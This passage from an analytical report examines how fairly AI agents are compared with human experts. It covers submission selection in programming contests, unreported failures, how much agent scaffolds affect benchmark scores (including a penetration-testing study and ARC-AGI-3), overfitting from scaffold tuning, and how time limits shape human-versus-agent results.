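The gold line was 438.3 points, and changing only the selector moved the result from 161 points below it to about eight above. Majority voting barely beat random choice because the model rarely solved the hardest subtasks. Submitting the longest reasoning, which resembles the rule OpenAI had used for o3, came last. The winning score is from a single run on problems that were already public, and only two of the seven selectors reached gold, so a repeat could easily fall below the line. The evidence that selection matters is much stronger, since the tournament beat random choice by almost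 150 points. Ranking the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as generating them.

A system can also learn from its submissions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller open model on the same olympiad. In each round, the model generated 40 programs for a subtask and submitted a selection of them, and the official verdicts went into the prompt for the next round. Human contestants get this kind of oracle feedback too, and the UK AI Security Institute has also measured its effect on agents. The model scored 439.28, one point above the gold line, with at most 2,000 programs per subtask, and could reach 507.66 with 5,000. Yang and colleagues say the procedure follows the official rules, but they allow 50 rounds for each subtask, while the olympiad allows 50 submissions for a whole problem. A count of submissions per problem would show whether the model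 stayed within the olympiad's limit.

The chip company Nvidia took a similar approach into the 2026 olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) first reports tests of a small model on the 2025 problems. Specialised training raised its score from 130 to 291, and a procedure for revising programs after feedback added slightly more, raising it to 468. A larger system then worked on the 2026 problems during the contest, under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. It scored 535.4, while the best human scored 498.27 and the gold line was 361.12. This is a much better comparison than a later test on published problems, because the system worked under the contest's own limits and nobody could adjust it after seeing the official tests.

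### Submissions at the 2025 ICPC finals

The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is a team contest for university students. The 2025 finals had 12 problems and lasted five hours. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved, then by total time, with 20 minutes added for each rejected submission on a problem they later solve. The final scoreboard (ICPC, 2025) lists every team's submissions, so readers can compare them with what is known about the AI systems.

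| Entrant | Problems solved | Submissions | Samples generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 12 | 20 | Not disclosed |
| St. Petersburg State University | 11 | 21 | – |
| University of Tokyo | 10 | 11 | – |
| Beijing Jiaotong University | 10 | 18 | – |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 | 17 | Not disclosed |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2, tested later | 10 | Up to 100 on each of eight problems, more on two | Up to 1,000 per problem |

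OpenAI's total comes from a statement by its researcher Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted on Willison's blog (2025). The system's first answer was correct on 11 problems, and the hardest took nine submissions. GPT-5 and an experimental model generated solutions, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Both could run code but had no internet access. The count of 17 submissions for Gemini comes from a comment on a Codeforces thread started by jonathanirvings.

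Judged by submissions alone, OpenAI and Google had no unfair advantage. They used about 1.7 submissions for each problem solved, while the 139 human teams averaged 2.1. Tokyo did better than either company, with nine of its ten problems accepted on the first submission. The same commenter on the Codeforces thread also asked how many solutions the systems had generated before submitting. Lin and Cheng (2025) write in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran tests and improved their work using all the attempts, but they don't say how many solutions the agents generated. They add that the ICPC confirmed only that the solutions were correct and did not examine the system or the process.

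Nemotron-Cascade 2 had a different advantage. A problem solved on the hundredth submission would carry 1,980 minutes of penalties, more than the winning university's total of 1,478 minutes for all 11 of its problems. The model would still have ranked above every team that solved nine, because teams are ranked first by the number of problems solved. Its claim to fourth place is correct under the scoring rule, but that rank is weak evidence of how often its first answer is right.

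### Whether discarded samples should count

One view is that hidden samples are like the ideas a contestant tries on paper and abandons, which judges don't count. Counting samples can also be arbitrary. A model that writes ten programs in one long run has produced one sample, but if it writes them in ten short runs, it has produced ten. As o3 shows, developers can move the work of trying and checking into the sample. A rule that penalised samples would favour one long run over several short ones even when both used the same total computation.

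Discarded programs still take time or money to produce. A contestant with ten hours for six problems has an average of 100 minutes for each, which is too little to write thousands of complete programs. A company can produce that many in the same time by running many copies of a model at once, but it pays for every copy. Contestants also choose what to submit using their own judgement, while OpenAI's engineers designed and tuned the procedure that chose o1-ioi's submissions.

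How much these costs matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that a system would have won a contest, hidden samples are legitimate because the rules limit only time and submissions, and the system kept to both limits. A claim of equal cost has to include every token used to generate and select answers, and the total number of tokens is a better measure than the number of samples. If the claim is about first-try reliability, the whole procedure counts as one attempt, even if it generates 195,000 programs. Evaluators would have to repeat the procedure several times to measure that reliability, but the cost of large runs discourages this.

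If a human chooses among the outputs, the result belongs to that person and the model together.

### Failures nobody announces

Failed attempts can also go unreported. Suppose 20 companies each enter a system with a 10% chance of a gold-medal score, and a company issues a press release only if it succeeds. The chance of at least one press release is 88%. Readers would have no way of knowing that the result was, in effect, a pass@20.

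Large collections of successes raise the same problem. Palazzolo reports in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems in October 2026. Each correct solution shows that the system can solve that problem, regardless of any failures on others. But 722 successes would be a success rate of 72% if the system had tried 1,000 problems, and less than 4% if it had tried 20,000. To judge whether the system is likely to solve her own problem, a mathematician needs to know how many problems it tried.

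Records of human successes have the same gap, since mathematicians publish their theorems but rarely the months they spent on failed approaches. Comparing the 722 papers with human publications would measure output, not who is more likely to solve a given problem. To measure that, both sides need the same list of problems, fixed in advance. Contests do this for their human entrants and also list the failures. The ICPC scoreboard, for example, includes a team that made five submissions and solved nothing. But an AI company can usually decide after the event whether to publish its result. OpenAI did publish o1-ioi's score of 213 points, which makes the company's later successes at the olympiad easier to interpret.

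Smaller omissions occur within a single evaluation. In the same paper, OpenAI tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each model had five tries to fix each bug, and a task counted as failed only after all five. The paper doesn't specify how OpenAI determined that a try had failed. If it used the benchmark's hidden tests, the result was a pass@5, and a programmer with one try would need a much better first answer than the model's to match it. OpenAI also repeated runs that ended in a system failure, such as a frozen container, until it had a valid attempt. That is reasonable if the model didn't cause the failure, but an agent can also crash its own environment, which is a failed attempt.

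Evaluators should decide before the first run which faults allow either side another try, and publish how many repeats each side had. A human expert whose computer freezes should get the same treatment as an agent that hits a similar fault. Testing during a live contest, as Ginsburg reports for 2026, prevents a team from tuning its system on the problems and running it again. The team could still leave a bad score unreported, so its entry needs to be public before the contest starts.

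## Choosing the scaffold and tools

OpenAI's hand-built strategy for choosing submissions at the informatics olympiad was one part of a scaffold. A scaffold can contribute much more, so evaluators comparing an agent with people have to decide how much help the scaffold may give the model and what help the people should get.

### What a scaffold adds

Besides giving the model tools, a scaffold supplies instructions, sometimes with a written guide to the type of task. It can also make the model write a plan before acting or review its work afterwards. Some scaffolds can give separate parts of the job to sub-agents, which are further copies of the model, or run several attempts and choose among them. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who analysed how scaffolds affect scores and costs, list these functions.

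The scaffold also manages the model's memory, though this is less visible. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so on a long task the scaffold must shorten or drop some material. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of one coding scaffold. The first gave the model the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. With a small window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt, the same model completely fixed 43 of 169 software bugs with the first version and 72 with the second.

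Changes like these could help with almost any long task. A bespoke scaffold can help more, because its builders can include what they know about one task. Suppose an agent keeps losing a puzzle game. An engineer watches the replays, sees that the model confuses two kinds of object, and writes code that labels every object before the model sees the screen. The score rises because the engineer, not the model, found the problem. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, describe what improves in such cases as "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". In the extreme case, the model contributes nothing. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, and the team behind the benchmark released a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

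### A controlled test on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of tasks for a general assistant, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models on 139 of its questions, 53 from the easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts per question. Each model worked in three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again.
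- Planner-Actor-Rater, in which the model plays three roles: one divides up the task, one does the parts and one reviews progress.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a plan without using tools and then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault cut short some of the runs with Claude models, so Starace calculated the results both without those runs and with them counted as failures.

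| Model | Level 1, without faulty runs | Level 2, without faulty runs | Level 2, faulty runs as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

The largest gap between scaffolds is 28 points: Opus answered 84% of the Level 2 questions correctly with Planner-Actor-Rater and 56% with ReAct. If one company tested Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater and another tested a rival model with ReAct, readers could easily attribute a difference caused by the scaffolds to the models.

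Before collecting any data, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. The three Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, with a gap of 25 points for the smallest and 3 for the largest. They don't fit it at Level 2, where Opus has the largest gap of all. Opus may be able to do most of the easy tasks in any scaffold and need the extra structure only for harder ones, but the data aren't enough to tell.

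The 28-point figure is also less reliable than it looks. ReAct had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so part of the gap may come from the tools. The gap also halves if the faulty runs count as failures. Excluding those runs is reasonable because the models didn't cause the fault. But the fault occurred when an attempt to fetch a web page returned an error, so the excluded runs may have been on harder questions. In total, 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished.

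Starace had also planned to switch on the models' reasoning mode, which has them work through a problem at length before answering, but left it off because of the cost. A reasoning model may plan and check its work without a scaffold that prompts it to. The gaps could therefore be smaller when people use the models as they normally do, with reasoning on.

The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of structure. Gemini, which the fault did not affect, scored 86% on Level 2 with planner-then-executor and 75% with Planner-Actor-Rater. This suggests that structure alone can change a score by about ten points, although the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap.

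### Evidence of smaller effects

In February 2026, METR found that using two commercial scaffolds had almost no effect on the time horizons it measured. The scaffolds were Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding products that each company has tuned to its own models. Sceptics had asked whether these would give much longer time horizons than the scaffolds METR normally uses, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, some sub-agents propose several possible actions and others rate them. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with its existing measurements.

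To judge the uncertainty, METR repeated the comparison on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. METR also checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but raising its token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary result.

This may be partly because Anthropic and OpenAI design these products for a user who checks in on the work, while METR's tasks run with nobody present. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there. METR's early measurements also suggest that each model was already in the better of the two general scaffolds, which made it harder to detect a difference between those scaffolds and the commercial products. The test shows that a general scaffold can be good enough for tasks like METR's, but a product might still do better in its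 normal use.

Several larger tests of coding scaffolds agree with METR. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds and also repeated runs unchanged. Swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as running the same one again. Without the repeats, ordinary variation between runs would have looked like a scaffold effect. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points between three scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. An agent's score in a general scaffold may therefore be a fair guide to its ability but a poor one to the cost of its work.

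The scaffold's effect also depends on what the score is meant to show. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) gave three models three runs at each of 36 AI research tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the best-of-three score by at most 0.035 for any model. It had more effect on the average score, which rose by 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code when the model moved from Claude Code to its own maker's scaffold. The better scaffold mostly made good runs more frequent, which matters more for how reliably a model succeeds on its first try than for the best result it can achieve.

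There are large exceptions. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, *Finding the Right Fit* reports that Claude beat GPT in one scaffold and lost to it in three others, by as much as 30 points. A poor connection between a scaffold and a benchmark can lower scores by even more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

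The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives evidence that stronger models depend less on scaffolds, contrary to Starace's result. On a benchmark of software bugs, published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 34% to 54% across scaffolds, while those for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73% to 78%. This evidence is weaker than a controlled test because the scores come from different teams and mix two versions of Opus.

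Gundlach and colleagues give the highest estimate of how much scaffolds matter. They analysed a public leaderboard covering 18 models, many of them tested in both a general scaffold and a specialist one for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. After adjusting for cost and benchmark, they found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found the reverse on 642 coding tasks, where the model explained 2.7% of the variation in success and the scaffold 0.3%.

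Both findings can be correct, because the share of variation that a factor explains depends on the range of examples compared. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* compared three scaffolds that all suit coding. Gundlach and colleagues compared specialist scaffolds with one particular general scaffold, in which the model must write Python code for every action, and they stress that a different baseline would have changed their results. Their analysis shows that the wrong scaffold can greatly reduce performance, but it doesn't measure the effect of switching between two good ones.

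### GPT-5 against ten penetration testers

A penetration test is an authorised search for security weaknesses in a computer system. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several agents test the same live university network of about 8,000 machines. They built a scaffold for this work, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs sub-agents and a separate step checks findings before submission. Testers earned points for the technical difficulty and seriousness of each weakness they found. The published ranking includes GPT-5 in ARTEMIS, in Codex and in CyAgent, an existing scaffold for security tasks.

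| Agent | Score | Reports submitted | Valid reports | Professionals outscored, of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 95.2 | 11 | 82% | 9 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% | 5 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% | 2 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% | 0 |

A reporter could use the last three rows to claim that GPT-5 is about as good as a typical professional, that it beats only the weakest two of the ten, or that it loses to all of them.

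Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours by dividing the work into sessions and summarising its progress between them. On Cybench, a set of smaller, self-contained security exercises, GPT-5 scored 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. They conclude that ARTEMIS improves planning and execution but doesn't add security knowledge. Testing the scaffolds only on short exercises would have missed most of ARTEMIS's effect.

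Lin and colleagues scored only the first 10 of ARTEMIS's 16 hours, to match the time they had asked the professionals to spend. This made the clock times similar, but ARTEMIS ran up to eight sub-agents at once, and 2.8 on average, while each professional worked alone. The top-ranked professional had an advantage too, having studied the network from outside before receiving the study's equipment.

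ARTEMIS also submitted more false reports. Eight of the ten professionals submitted only valid findings, whereas 45% of the reports from ARTEMIS with GPT-5 were false. The scoring formula deducts nothing for false reports, although a client's staff would have to investigate each one. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 finished 0.2 points ahead of the next professional, whose reports were all valid, so a deduction of one point would have reversed their order.

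With GPT-5, ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour and outscored five professionals. With several models, it outscored nine but cost about $59 an hour, nearly as much as a professional at roughly $60. The ARTEMIS figures cover only model fees, not the time of the research team member who watched the agents throughout.

Lin and colleagues tested ten professionals and did one main run of each ARTEMIS version, which they acknowledge is too little data for statistical tests. Repeating the study could easily change the order of participants with neighbouring ranks. The same team built ARTEMIS and wrote the scoring rules, which reward technical difficulty more than ordinary penetration testing does. The study supports the claim that GPT-5's rank depends on its scaffold much more strongly than the claim that an agent would beat nine out of ten professionals elsewhere.

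### Tuning a scaffold until it fits the questions

Developers often tune a scaffold by trying many versions on a small set of validation questions and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose each of 50 versions has a true accuracy of 50%. On 100 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 50 scores will be about 61% on average, 11 points too high through luck alone. On fresh questions, the winning version will probably score about 50%.

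Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found a drop of about this size. They tested three automated methods in which a model writes scaffolds, tries them on about 100 questions from the AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, and selects the best. Accuracy fell by more than 10% between the validation questions and the next year's contest. The newer contest was probably harder, but a simple majority vote, which needed no search, lost only about 5% and did better on that contest than all the scaffolds the models had written.

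Lehmann and Vahdati found a similar gap when models built their own scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3. Each model studied its results on five games and revised its scaffold twice. Across 27 projects, the revisions raised the average score by 8.4 points on those five games and by 2.8 points on twenty games not used in the tuning. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point gain runs from −1.4 to 7.4, so the revisions may not have helped on new games.

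Tuning a scaffold on the test tasks gives the agent an unfair advantage over a human baseliner who sees each task only once. The published score includes all the gains that came from luck, because nobody tests the scaffold on new tasks, where a drop would show up.

### Fair elicitation or hidden human help

Supporters of bespoke scaffolds see them as a way to elicit abilities the model already has. They argue that if a model fails because it can't see its earlier notes, the test is at fault, and that people also rely on tools and training that others created. Critics reply that with a sufficiently detailed scaffold, the test measures the engineers' skill rather than the model's. Much of this debate now concerns ARC-AGI-3, whose organisers have revised their position on scaffolds.

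The games show a grid of coloured squares, with no stated rules or goal. A player's score depends on how many actions it takes to finish each level, compared with people playing for the first time. The ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, wants to measure how well AI systems handle tasks that nobody has prepared them for, so at the launch in March 2026 it ruled out scaffolds for official scores. Every model got the same short prompt and no added tools, and none scored above 0.5%. Scaffold builders could post their results on a separate community leaderboard.

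*ARC-AGI-3* defends the rule with an experiment. Researchers built scaffolds using only three games, and the organisers then tested the scaffolds on the full public set. On one game outside the original three, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a scaffold from Duke University and 0% without it. On another such game, it scored 0% either way. The organisers concluded that gains from such engineering don't carry over to unseen games. But the Duke scaffold's gains did carry over to at least one unseen game, though not reliably.

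A minimal scaffold can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old messages instead of dropping them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. People can remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so in this respect OpenAI's settings were closer to human conditions than the official ones.

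In response, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, said that scaffolds made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remain off limits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He considers general settings acceptable if the provider did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates a "potential parity issue", but accepts this if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

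ARC Prize now has two official conditions and labels every result with the one it used. The Standard harness gives all models the same minimal interface and lets them carry notes forward. The Provider Adapter uses each company's own general features for managing long conversations. Added tools are disabled unless the organisers declare them, and companies can't use the evaluation for repeated tuning.

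The choice of harness still makes a very large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With that harness for both models, the comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement but excludes the 37 points that Astra gained from the adapter.

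Custom scaffolds have done just as well on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game and use it to plan. This setup scored 98.98%. With the same models, Claude Code without special preparation scored 42.83%, a figure that Lehmann and Vahdati cite. For the higher result, the team used a stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better score.

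Whether a bespoke scaffold is fair depends on the claim being tested. A government worried about misuse should want the best scaffold an attacker could plausibly build, since the danger is the same whether the insight comes from the model or the scaffold's builders. An employer should test the scaffold its staff will use, and count the engineers' time if someone has to build it. A bespoke scaffold is unsuitable for testing whether a model can master unfamiliar work as people do, because its builders have already done some of the learning. Gundlach and colleagues give leaderboards similar advice. They recommend using the scaffold people will use to predict typical performance, and the best of several scaffolds to estimate maximum performance.

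The boundary between model and scaffold also changes over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique outsiders applied to GPT-3, and that OpenAI later built it into o1. The same technique may therefore count as part of the scaffold in one evaluation and as part of the model in another a year later.

### Rules for a fair test

Evaluators should freeze the scaffold, including its prompts, tools, model settings and retry rules, before the agent sees any test task. A dated copy lets others check that nothing changed. Evaluators should tune the scaffold on a separate set of tasks. Comparing the last few candidates on another fresh set removes much of the luck in the first selection. If evaluators have to repair the scaffold during the test, they should publish the scores from before and after the repair.

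Evaluators should also disclose who tuned the scaffold, how many hours they worked, how many versions they tried and which tasks they saw. When comparing several models, evaluators should put similar effort into tuning for each. Starace notes that METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others. Readers need such figures to judge whether a model did poorly because it is weak or because its scaffold was tuned less.

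People should get tools equivalent to the agent's, in a form they can use. If the agent can run programs and keep notes, they should be able to as well, and if its prompt contains an expert's checklist, they should get the checklist too. TasteVal, for example, gave both sides the same fixed model to write code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold that let it write and run code, and described the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. For an agent with many sub-agents, a team of people may be a fairer comparison than one person.

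Evaluators should report an agent's scores with both a general scaffold and a custom one, and run at least one of them twice to show how much scores vary by chance. Suppose an agent scores 71 with a scaffold that took two engineers 300 hours to build, and 58 and 60 in two runs with plain ReAct. If experts with equivalent tools score 65, reporting only the 71 would hide that the agent beats them only with the engineers' help.

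## Setting the time limit

The ten-hour limit in the penetration-testing study put ARTEMIS and the professionals on equal terms only in clock time. Evaluators have to decide which kind of time to limit before they decide how much of it to allow.

### Clock time, labour and running time

Wall-clock time is the time from the start of an attempt to its end. Active human labour is the part of that time a person spends working on the task, excluding sleep, meals and errands. The agent's running time is the total time its copies spend working.

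Clock time and labour are the same when one person works through a two-hour test without a break, but they differ over longer periods. Someone who puts seven hours a day into a two-week contest does 98 hours of labour in 336 hours of clock time, while one copy of an agent could run for all 336. Eight copies running at once for two hours use 16 hours of running time. ARTEMIS had 2.8 sub-agents working at once on average, so it did roughly 28 hours of agent work in ten hours of clock time.

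On some tasks, running more copies of an agent helps less than giving one copy more hours. METR points out that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could finish it in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. In an hour, 16 copies can solve 16 times as many of the mathematics problems as one copy, but on the debugging they mostly provide 16 separate attempts.

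The amount of work an agent does in an hour varies. METR doesn't publish how long agents take on its tasks, because the time depends heavily on which company serves the model and how the agent is set up. An agent could write exactly the same text and miss a deadline on a slow server but meet it on a fast one. This is one reason to limit tokens as well as hours.

### Why short limits favour agents

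People spend much of a short test working out what the task is. Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, describes a two-hour programming test for applicants to Anthropic, who typically spend half the time reading and understanding the problem before they try to improve anything. If reading takes an hour whatever the limit, a person has one hour left to work in a two-hour test, three in a four-hour test and seven in an eight-hour test. Cutting the limit from four hours to two then removes two thirds of the person's working time. An agent reads the same material so quickly that it loses almost no working time.

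According to METR, once agents start a task they can solve, they also typically finish it several times faster than people do, largely because they take fewer steps. They often write a whole program in one go, where a person would build it piece by piece and look things up along the way.

Reading takes up an even larger share of the time on very short tasks. Witkin recounts in *Against the METR graph* that METR's staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Evaluators who want to measure problem-solving skill can let people read before the clock starts, but reading time should count if the claim is about how soon a customer gets a result.

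People catch up with agents as the time limit grows. *RE-Bench* collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts at seven AI research engineering tasks, and compared them with agents built on models from 2024. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total over several attempts, so this result compares the best of several eight-hour human attempts with the best of the agents' attempts. It doesn't show what one person could do in four working days. METR's other example of people overtaking agents when given more time is PaperBench, in which both try to reproduce published AI research.

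### Anthropic's hiring test

Hume is a lead on the Anthropic team that makes programs run faster on AI chips. The team has tested applicants with a take-home exercise since early 2024. Applicants receive a slow program for a simulated chip and try to make it finish in as few clock cycles (the chip's basic unit of time) as possible. About 1,000 people took the test in the first year and a half, and they were allowed to use AI tools.

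The test originally had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude Code. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then wrote a faster program than almost any candidate had written in four hours. Hume rewrote the test to start where Opus 4 began to have difficulty, and cut the limit to two hours because candidates had trouble finding four hours in their schedules.

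The new version worked for several months, until Hume gave it to Claude Opus 4.5. The model reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded that memory access was too slow to allow further progress. Most people reach the same conclusion. Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, and after some thought it found the trick for getting past the memory bottleneck. After two hours, it had matched the best result any human had achieved in that time.

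The person who set that human record had used Claude 4 heavily and steered it, so Opus 4.5 matched a skilled engineer who had an AI model's help. The hint weakens the result because knowing that a much better score is possible gives a worker a reason to continue past an apparent barrier, and the model had given up before Hume intervened. The session therefore shows what Opus 4.5 could do with one useful sentence from an expert, but doesn't show that it could reliably succeed on its first try.

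Anthropic also ran its models in what Hume calls a test-time compute harness, a scaffold for spending more computation on one problem.

| Cycles | Model | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4 | Many hours in the harness |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual Claude Code session, about equal to the best human result in two hours |
| 1,579 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours in the harness |
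| 1,548 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than two hours in the harness |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours in the harness |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours in an improved harness |

After two hours in the harness, Opus 4.5 reached a count 12% below the best human two-hour result. Another nine and a half hours lowered the count by only a further 6%. The improved harness lowered it by another 8%, but part of that gain may come from a longer run. Hume doesn't say how many copies of the model the harness used, so "two hours" may mean far more than two hours of running time when added up across copies.

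People did better still without a time limit. Hume reports that the fastest human program ever submitted was substantially better than anything Claude had achieved, even with extensive computation. But Hume gives neither its cycle count nor the hours spent on it, so readers can't tell how long people needed to overtake the model. Anthropic has published the exercise as an open challenge and invited anyone who gets below 1,487 cycles to write in. The published counts end with Opus 4.5. Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2, so people may no longer be ahead.

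While looking for a replacement test, Hume nearly made the opposite mistake of giving the model too little time. A new problem about rearranging data on a chip seemed too hard for Opus 4.5, but the model solved it when Hume let it think for longer. Anthropic now gives applicants a set of unusual programming puzzles, chosen because Opus 4.5 did worse than people on them.

### Two weeks of a programming contest

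Hume's figures give a known time for only one point on the human curve, the two-hour record. AtCoder Heuristic Contest 014, held in 2022, supplies many more. It lasted two weeks and set a single puzzle about drawing rectangles on a grid of dots. Nobody knows the best possible solution, so contestants could keep improving their programs, and the leaderboard kept each person's best score. Coding agents were not yet widely available, so the contestants worked without them.

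Researchers later gave the same puzzle to two agents, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent made five 24-hour runs. Like the contestants, the agents could submit programs, see their scores and revise. If an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its session. They then compared the best scores the agents had reached at various times with those of the top ten and top 50 contestants.

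A gain of one point may be trivial early in such a contest and very hard near the end. The researchers therefore counted how often one side's score beat the other's, and converted these win rates into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. This also allowed them to calculate what mere repetition would achieve. Suppose one side keeps the best of k_a independent attempts and the other keeps the best of k_b, with all the attempts equally good on average and equally variable. Each of the k_a + k_b attempts is then equally likely to be the best of all, so

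P(a beats b) = k_a / (k_a + k_b)

A side with twice as many attempts wins two times out of three, which is a lead of about 120 Elo points. Each further doubling adds another 120 points, so repeated sampling is a straight line on a graph of rating against the logarithm of time spent. If a worker's rating climbs faster than this line, the worker gains more from continuing than from starting afresh, presumably by learning from earlier attempts. If it climbs more slowly, fresh attempts would have been a better use of the time.

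Both agents improved quickly in the first few hours, but their ratings then flattened towards 24 hours and fell below their lines, even though a run could use up to 100 million tokens. The top contestants started more slowly but kept improving for days. Their ratings climbed faster over those days than repeated sampling would predict, and they finished far ahead of the agents.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. The researchers chose the contestants by their final standings, which favours people who improved late in the contest, but they included every agent run. The comparison also covers only one puzzle, and no agent ran for the full two weeks. On the other hand, the contestants' clock time includes nights and perhaps full-time jobs, so they improved faster per hour of work than the curves suggest. The agents may also have benefited from solutions to the 2022 contest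 in their models' training data. The evidence that humans lead these agents after two weeks is therefore convincing, but the exact shape of the human curve is less certain.

### Eighteen hours against one

Humans and agents can also work at very different speeds when they have no shared time limit. In *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), finance professionals and agents built spreadsheet models of companies, for example to value a proposed takeover. Experts graded human and agent work on ten of the benchmark's 25 tasks, using a detailed marking scheme for each type of spreadsheet model.

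| | Human experts | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score | 77.2% | 70.9% | 61.8% |
| Average hours per task | 18.3 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Tasks on which the agent beat the human | – | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Spreadsheets easier to rebuild than to repair | 1 | 2 | 6 |

If we treat the ten tasks as a random sample, the 95% interval for the human lead is roughly 5 to 26 points over Opus and about −2 to 14 points over GPT-5.4. Chance could explain the lead over GPT-5.4, so the evidence that people did better work than GPT-5.4 is weak. There is very strong evidence that GPT-5.4 was faster.

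The result doesn't show who would do better with equal time. The quickest human attempt took 6.5 hours, so a professional stopped after one hour would have had little to hand in. The agents never worked for 18 hours, and Krumdick and colleagues deliberately gave them a minimal scaffold. With a few more hours to check its spreadsheets, an agent might have removed some of the errors graders found, such as formulas linked to the wrong period and fixed numbers where a formula belonged. It might also have repeated them, because neither agent showed much sign of verifying its work.

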